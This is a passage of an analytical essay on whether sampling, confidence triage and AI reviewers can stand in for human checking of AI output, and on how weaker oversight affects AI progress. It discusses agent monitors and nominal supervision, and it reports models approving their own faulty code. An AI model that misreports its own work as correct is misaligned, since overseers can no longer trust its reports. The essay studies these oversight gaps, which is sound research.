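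Comprehension audits could handle rising volume better, because the number needed to detect a problem depends on the share of projects that would fail, which needn't fall as AI errors become rarer. A company that produced ten times as much code could still learn from 17 audits whether a quarter of its projects had nobody who understood them. If so, it would know that its reviewers were approving work they couldn't explain, but it would still have to find the errors.

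## Can sampling and automated review replace checking everything?

An organisation that can't afford to have people read everything can either have them check only part of the output or use software to do the checking.

### How many clean samples are enough?

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its AI errs in fewer than one output in a thousand. It picks outputs at random, checks them carefully and finds nothing wrong. If the AI error rate were *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs would all be right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the organisation needs that chance to be at most 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* has to be at least 3, so

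*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

By the "rule of three", a reviewer needs 300 error-free samples to show that the error rate is below 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

The required sample size doesn't depend on how much the AI produces. At 11.5 minutes each, 3,000 outputs take 575 hours to check, whether the AI writes 100,000 a year or ten million. Reading all 100,000 would take about 19,000 hours. Sampling therefore remains practical as volume rises, but it takes more time as errors become rarer.

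In practice the sample usually has to be larger. If the checkers find a single error, they need about 4,700 samples to reach the same conclusion. An AI that errs at half the target rate would get through 3,000 checks without an error only about one time in five. The rule also assumes that checkers catch every error in the sample. If they catch 70%, they need about 4,300 samples with no errors found, and if they catch 39%, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did, they need 7,700. Checkers also miss the largest share of errors when errors are rare, so the organisation should plant known errors in the sample to measure their catch rate.

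A random audit measures reliability but barely improves it. If 100,000 outputs contain 100 errors, a sample of 3,000 will include about three of them, and the other 97 or so will go out. The result also applies only to the system and mix of work sampled. If only 30 of the 3,000 sampled outputs were contracts, and all 30 were correct, the error rate for contracts could still be as high as 10%.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

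People can instead check the outputs the AI is least sure about. This can catch many more errors for the same amount of reading, but only if the AI tends to be less sure when it is wrong.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state their confidence in each answer. Under their scheme, answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician and the rest go through unchecked. The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system passed only if they could be statistically confident that it and the clinicians together would be right at least 76% of the time.

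| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share right after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems were 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to reach the target. Calculating from these figures, about 78% of GPT-5.4's unchecked answers were right, compared with 84% of Sonnet 5's. If clinicians had reviewed the same number of cases chosen at random, the final scores would have been about 80% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for Sonnet 5. Choosing cases by the AI's confidence therefore added about three points for GPT-5.4 and eight for Sonnet 5.

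Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12), so a buyer who compares only accuracy scores can't tell how much checking a system will need. Comparisons at a single target are noisy, though. Two other systems with identical accuracy needed 61.9% and 33.9% review, and the one that needed more had the more informative confidence. It needed more because its nearest usable threshold went far past the target.

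No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which may be generous because the AI sends them the harder ones. GPT-5.4 would still pass if reviewers got 80.5% right, and Sonnet 5 if they got 67.7% right. Even with the 90% assumption, a target of 85% would save clinicians little work, because every system had to send them more than 90% of cases.

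*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool did not state its confidence, people had to review everything because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When a tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, people had to review 49% of the output, and the remaining errors made up at most 1% of the output in 17 of 20 tests. But when the tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence barely indicated whether they were right.

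An organisation can combine the two methods by randomly auditing the outputs that skipped review. Triage alone would never catch errors the AI makes confidently, but an audit of 300 unreviewed outputs would probably find at least one error if more than 1% of them were wrong.

### How much do automated reviewers catch?

Software can also read everything, and language-model reviewers already comment on most pull requests at some companies. Three benchmarks measured how many real problems in code these reviewers find. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI reviews with the problems human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) started from confirmed bugs and traced them back to the pull requests that contained them.

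| Benchmark | What the AI had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, March | Problems people raised in 350 pull requests | 15% to 31%, across eight models |
| Yang and colleagues, October | One confirmed bug in each of 1,000 open-source tasks | 71.9% for the best model |
| Pereira and colleagues, November | One confirmed bug in each of 174 pull requests | About 33% for the best systems |

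The benchmarks used different bugs and different AI reviewers. The best systems in the November benchmark ran on OpenAI models from 2025, which either read the change once or revised their own review. Yang and colleagues tested agents that could explore the whole codebase, and counted a bug as caught if it appeared among an agent's top five comments. Their best result came from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, caught 47.7%, so measurements soon understate what AI reviewers can do.

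Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the change. Human review had presumably missed most of these, so an AI reviewer could catch many bugs that people miss. However, the open-source fixes may have been in the models' training data. On a large company's private code, which was not in that data, the agents' catch rate was up to 25.5 percentage points lower.

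*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both catches and false alarms on short programs that had passed their visible tests. Some had silent defects, which a larger hidden set of tests revealed. After eight readings, an AI reviewer from a different company than the AI that wrote the code had flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, less than half that of the teaching-video experts in *EduPanel*.

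If the same rates held for 1,000 pull requests, ten of them defective, the AI would flag three of the defective ones and 158 of the good ones. A person who read only the flagged pull requests would skip 84% of the total, but only about one in 54 of those they read would be defective, and they would never see the other seven defective ones.

Asking an AI for a more thorough review mostly lowers its threshold for reporting a defect. When Dong added one sentence telling the AI to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the share of defects it caught rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 21 points. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that more detailed prompts can lead models to report errors that don't exist.

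On scientific code, Dong's reviewer did better, flagging 62% of defective programs and 20% of correct ones in a single reading, a d′ of about 1.1. After eight readings, detection had risen to 73%, but false alarms had also risen, to 36%.

### Reviewers with the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer may misunderstand a task in the same way as the AI that did it. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors in a general test. An AI author then makes 100 errors. Half are slips, which the reviewer catches at its usual rate. The other half come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, so it catches none of them.

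| Number of such reviewers | Errors left if reviewers miss independently | Errors left if they share half the author's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 65 |
| 2 | 9 | 55 |
| 3 | 3 | 51 |

The first reviewer catches 35 errors instead of 70, and no number of similar reviewers can reduce the total below 50.

Real models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. The paper also found that more accurate models share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although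 at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

This weakens a proposal in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human inspection of code. To guard against missed defects, the paper recommends approving a change only if several independent agents all agree. It also warns that an agent may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to write.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that a different model is not automatically a better reviewer. Two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then each reviewed and rewrote both sets without running any code.

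| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Share right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |

Claude fixed most of GPT-5.5's wrong programs but few of its own. Claude may have a blind spot for its own errors, or those problems may have been hard, since GPT-5.5 fixed only three of Claude's ten wrong programs. The weaker model also made the stronger model's work worse, much as people do when they override an AI that is better at the task.

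Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some benefit from using a mix of models as reviewers. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing. Song also reports that some records for the same-model reviews could not be verified.

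Self-review still catches many errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 security flaws in code they had written. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted old Python code to a newer version, then caught about 68% of the conversions that silently changed what the code did. But one model approved all of its own conversions with this fault. Several models correctly explained the Python version difference that had broken the code, then concluded that the code still worked.

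### Checks that do not tire

Other checks apply a fixed rule, so they work as well on the ten-thousandth item as on the first, however rare errors are. Looking up a citation is one example. Ahuja's software also checked whether each passage a tool quoted appeared in the source document, and more than 90% did. Neither check shows that the source supports the claim.

Dong tested a similar check that traced every number in a scientific report to the results file and the log of the calculation. The check flagged all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. On 140 faulty datasets, a fixed set of checks flagged 92 and the AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Combining checks that work differently partly avoids shared blind spots.

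Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. In Dong's experiment, an AI wrote two solutions to each of 540 small programming problems, and 110 of the solutions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. If an AI writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. People state a property, such as "the total never goes below zero", in a formal language, and software checks each step of a proof that the program always has that property. *Broken by Default* used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to prove that flaws in AI-written code were real. But a proof covers only the stated property. The billing program in *Looks Fine to Me* ignored refunds, yet it could still be proved never to produce a total below zero.

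### What is left for people

People still have to say what they want. Dong examined 57 programs with defects that AI reviewers had repeatedly missed, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of them the written instructions did not settle what the program should do. No reviewer could reliably have found those defects from the instructions, so the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than a better reviewer. The judgement is rough, since one of the raters had also run the experiments. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

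People also have to decide which errors matter, because that depends on who will use the work and how a mistake would affect them. This judgment is hard to automate partly because experts disagree. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, three developers classified 60 AI review comments, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

Somebody also has to audit the automated checkers, and reading their comments doesn't show which errors they missed. In the same benchmark, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Auditors would find such a gap by planting known errors and counting how many the checker catches.

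The answer key used to test a checker needs auditing too. One of Ahuja's answer keys wrongly classified a client under financial regulations. Two models that gave the right answer lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automated checks passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

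## Does weaker human checking delay or hasten transformative AI?

If people catch fewer of AI's errors, transformative AI could arrive later, because the systems would have to become reliable on their own. It could also arrive sooner, if organisations stop waiting for reviewers and accept the extra errors. The effect depends partly on the forecaster's milestone, because only some milestones include a human supervisor.

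### Milestones with and without a supervisor

Some milestones measure what a model can do without human help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length now doubles roughly every four months. Nobody corrects the model's work during the test, so weaker checking can't change the score.

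Other milestones measure supervised work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. They also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

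According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic similarly rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

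Transformative AI, as defined here, is a milestone for economic effect, as is a lasting doubling of research speed. Reaching such a milestone depends only on results. It doesn't matter who checked the work, but undetected errors make it less useful.

| What the milestone measures | Example | What happens if the supervisor stops looking |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided capability | Length of task a model completes alone | The score stays the same |
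| Supervised work | OpenAI's research intern, Anthropic's "leads" level | The AI can meet the milestone in name only |
| Economic effect | A lasting doubling of research speed | Work speeds up until undetected errors cost more time than checking did |

### Supervised in name only

On Anthropic's scale, AL4 differs from AL5 mainly in having a person who "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", according to the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote. They point out that this person doesn't have to understand the work. If the person approves outputs without checking them, the task still counts as AL4, although the AI has in effect worked alone. Anthropic's figures therefore wouldn't show how much its supervisors read.

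Less careful supervision can even raise the score. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. If a researcher tires of directing closely and starts approving whatever comes back, the task moves from AL3 to AL4 without any improvement in the AI. This probably explains little of a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, when the models also improved a great deal, but nobody outside the company can tell how much this contributed.

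Success rates have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But users don't correct errors they don't notice. Suppose Claude gets 60 tasks in 100 right and the judge relies entirely on the user's reaction. Then 64 tasks look successful if users notice 90% of the failures, and 76 if they notice 60%.

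Inattention is unlikely to explain most of the 50-point rise, though. If Claude had actually succeeded in 20% of tasks throughout, the share of its failures that users overlooked would have had to rise from about 8% to 70%. The judge may also spot failures that the user missed.

OpenAI's count of human interventions is also ambiguous, because fewer interventions could mean that agents need less help or that supervisors have stopped noticing when they need it. Of the figures either company publishes, Bodkin and colleagues consider this count the closest to a measure of staff understanding, but they add that it can't distinguish people who understand the code from people who only react to visible failures.

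### The case for delay

If people can't supply the missing reliability, the AI has to. Take a job that tolerates undetected errors in 1% of outputs. If its reviewer goes from missing one error in ten to missing three, the AI's own error rate has to fall from 10% to 3.3%. When AI error rates halve at a steady pace, the delay is

halving time × log₂(new miss rate / old miss rate).

The table uses two guesses for how long a model's error rate takes to halve. If a model's chance of failing is roughly proportional to task length, its error rate on a given short task halves each time METR's task length doubles, about every four months. The small gains Rabanser and colleagues measured suggest that reliability in ordinary work may improve much more slowly, so the last column assumes two years.

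| Reviewer's miss rate | AI error rate the job needs | Delay if errors halve every four months | Delay if errors halve every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | none |
| 30% | 3.3% | 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 60% | 1.7% | 10 months | 5.2 years |
| 100% | 1% | 13 months | 6.6 years |

The delay has a limit, because at worst reviewers miss every error, and it is shorter where they already missed many. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed about 61% of the silent defects. If they came to miss the rest too, the delay would be about three months at the faster pace and a year and a half at the slower one.

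Human review can also slow work down while it is still effective. Anthropic wrote that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" as AI produced more code. It calls this a sign of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 20 days of human checking. If AI does the other 80 days' work in eight, the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the checking would still take 20 days, so the project could run at most five times as fast.

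*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a similar limit into a model of the whole economy. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, and treats human time as the fundamental constraint and expert verifiers as scarce. It also calls AI-led verification an illusion. If that is right, cheaper AI work makes the experts who can check it more valuable and raises output less than one would expect from its price.

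The best-known case for slow change is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, partly because people and organisations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they bet that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using commercially. If they are right, a company that stopped checking would lose money and start checking again.

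Law and liability may keep people in the process even when companies would like to remove them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and detect and deal with anomalies. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article also expects overseers to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, without specifying how well. Article 14 concerns the design and oversight of each system, so it does not always require a person to approve every output.

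Courts can hold a person or company liable for an AI's mistake even where no rule requires human review. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, notes that no major jurisdiction treats an AI system as a legal person that could take the blame. People therefore remain liable, but they can check only so much while AI produces more every year. Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use will shrink in work where errors are very costly and no mechanical test can find them.

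Some institutions appear to be restricting what they accept instead of checking less. Naito reports that the preprint archive arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. A year earlier, its computer-science section had stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, because of a surge it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing.

Naito's forecast has a gap, however. Naito says that reducing autonomous use would be the rational response to rising losses, but also that overloaded reviewers don't notice the errors, so the losses stay hidden. People who don't see a loss have little reason to cut back. By that reasoning, use should keep growing until something goes badly wrong.

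### The case for hastening

Organisations can remove the bottleneck of human checking by approving work without looking at it. Peer review in AI research is already an example. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were written entirely by AI. About one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another AI conference, and USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented.

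Inside AI companies, agents now take far more actions than people could approve. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reviewing those decisions at one second each would occupy about 1,700 people full time. The monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour and don't replace code review, but the company did not wait until people could keep up before running agents at this scale.

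Software teams have made similar choices about code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers merged far more code without human review instead of limiting their output to what reviewers could check.

How much time this saves depends on how much time the extra errors waste. In the 100-day example, dropping the 20 days of human checking cuts the project from 28 days to eight before counting those errors, so it still finishes sooner if they waste fewer than 20 days. If AI also makes repairs ten times as fast, a fault that once took 50 days to fix takes five, and skipping the check still saves time.

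Errors in AI research can do more damage than this. A wrong experimental result can misdirect the next ten experiments. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model may never be found, and that correcting it is expensive because the company has to train the model again. Faster coding does not make up for the computing power that retraining uses.

Hidden errors also undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that self-interest will keep companies from using bad AI. A company stops using bad AI only if it can trace its losses to the AI. It will notice a chatbot that insults customers, but may not notice a forecasting model that is slightly wrong for two years. Other errors may harm clients or the public instead of the company, which then has even less reason to stop.

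Rules that require human oversight can make it easier to adopt AI sooner. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them. Requiring it can give a false sense of security, which helps governments adopt flawed algorithms and shifts the blame to the staff who use them. Green proposed that agencies first show evidence that oversight works, and that the public then have a say in whether to use the system. This would slow adoption much more than requiring a person to sign off does.

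Organisations might later lose the time they gain by dropping checks. Naito expects unnoticed risks to build up and then cause a sudden shock, rather than a steady stream of small failures that institutions can learn from. A serious accident could bring back strict review or lead to bans, delaying AI more than careful checking would have.

### The case for little effect

Weaker human checking may also matter little if better AI and automated review make up for it. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, all of which had got past whatever checks the company had at the time. If human reviewers caught 30% of bugs instead of 50%, but an automated reviewer caught a third of those they missed, about 47% of bugs would get through, slightly fewer than the 50% before. This assumes that the tool does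 equally well on the bugs people newly miss, and that AI-written code doesn't contain more bugs that the tool can't detect.

Some AI research barely needs a human checker, because a test can measure the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Nobody has to read the code to measure its speed, although the correctness checks could miss a fault.

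A more open-ended experiment shows the limit of this. Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so they needed to trust only the score. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that the company uses, and a person still had to check whether a high score reflected real progress.

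Naito says his argument does not apply to work that software can verify, or to work where an organisation controls how much comes in. Both exceptions partly apply to an AI company, because it can test much of its code automatically and decides how many agents to run. Patent offices and courts can't test their work this way or control how much of it comes in.

### The supervising driver

Car makers faced this choice earlier. In 2012, Google let employees use its self-driving cars on the motorway part of their commute. They promised to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera was filming them. In its October 2015 monthly report, Google described one who turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. The company concluded that people quickly trust a machine that works and then find it hard to switch back to driving, so it decided to build cars that did not need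 a driver to take over.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a human operator supervising it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about operators' automation complacency. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

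Each company's experience fits a different part of the argument. Google gave up on human supervision and had to make the car reliable without it. Waymo, which grew out of the project, first opened a fully driverless service to the general public in 2020, eight years after the commuting test. Uber went ahead with weak supervision and suspended its road tests for months after the crash. Meanwhile, other manufacturers sold large numbers of cars that steer and brake while the driver is supposed to watch, so nominally supervised driving became common long before driverless cars did.

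The comparison with driving is imperfect because a driver has seconds to notice a mistake, while a reviewer can usually stop and look something up. A crash is also obvious, and investigators can work out what caused it. Few errors in a contract or a research result are as obvious, so poor supervision of office work could go on for much longer before anything forces a change.

### What AI laboratories reported in 2026

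If dropping human review were enough to set off rapid progress, we should see it first at the leading AI companies. By Anthropic's count, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. So the review bottleneck did not prevent Anthropic from merging much more code. The company had also begun using an automated reviewer to read every proposed change.

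Research did not speed up to match. In its August risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In March, 130 of its research employees had estimated how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and higher output does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount.

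Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what these numbers imply. Suppose AI made coding eight times as fast and changed nothing else. Research as a whole would run twice as fast if coding had taken 57% of the time, so a smaller gain means that coding took less than that. The rest of the time could have gone to review, but it could also have gone to waiting for computers or deciding what to try. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The fact that research hasn't doubled in speed is therefore evidence of some bottleneck, but it doesn't show that human checking is the main one.

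OpenAI similarly reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025. It still expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. It also lists computing power as a limit that may become more important.

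Evidence from OpenAI also suggests that a strict review rule for one type of work would partly push researchers towards other work instead of stopping them. On 7 August, OpenAI moved research on its Astra model into more secure environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, while the power used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These were security restrictions, and a shortage of reviewers might have a different effect.

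All of these figures come from the companies. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the staff survey was a poor guide to the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are known to have difficulty estimating such things accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before research became fully automatic. A forecaster who waits for the first AL5 task could miss such a speed-up too.

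The evidence so far counts against the strong claim that weaker human checking alone would rapidly speed up AI development. It is not yet enough to tell whether dropping checks brings a modest gain, keeping them causes a modest delay, or neither has any effect.

### What the answer depends on

The answer depends most on whether something other than a person can verify the work. Where it can, people can check less without losing much, and this is partly true of AI research. Where it can't, the effect depends on who is harmed by a missed error and how soon they find out. The table gives a judgement for four kinds of work, based on the evidence above. Nobody has measured these effects directly.

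| Work | Can software check the result? | Who pays for a missed error? | Likely effect of weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software | Mostly, if the tests are good | The company, often within weeks | Little, or somewhat faster |
| AI research | Partly, through scores that may mislead | The company, possibly much later | Somewhat faster at first, then uncertain |
| Patents and court filings | Only simple points, such as whether a case exists | Mainly other people | Longer queues and limits on what people can submit |
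| Medical diagnosis | Rarely | Patients, and hospitals through liability | Slower approval for use without a doctor |

Whether weaker checking delays or hastens transformative AI also depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast checking declines. In the earlier example, if error rates halve every four months, losing a good reviewer entirely causes a delay of only about a year, and forecasters can almost ignore the subject. If error rates halve every two years, the delay is more than six years. It matters most at this slower pace whether the law requires real scrutiny or only a signature, because companies will want to use AI for years before it is reliable enough to work alone.

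Transformative AI may not need every field to advance at once. If AI research speeds up greatly with little human checking, it could later produce models reliable enough for medicine and law. But unnoticed faults in the research would matter more, because each new generation of models would build on them. Weaker checking could then hasten transformative AI but leave it less reliable than it would otherwise have been.

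AI companies could make this easier to judge by reporting, alongside the share of research that AI leads, the share of planted errors that the human supervisors of that work caught. If the catch rate held steady while AI's share of the research grew, that would mean the supervision was still having some effect. If it fell, that would show that part of the reported progress towards supervised milestones came from supervisors who had stopped checking.
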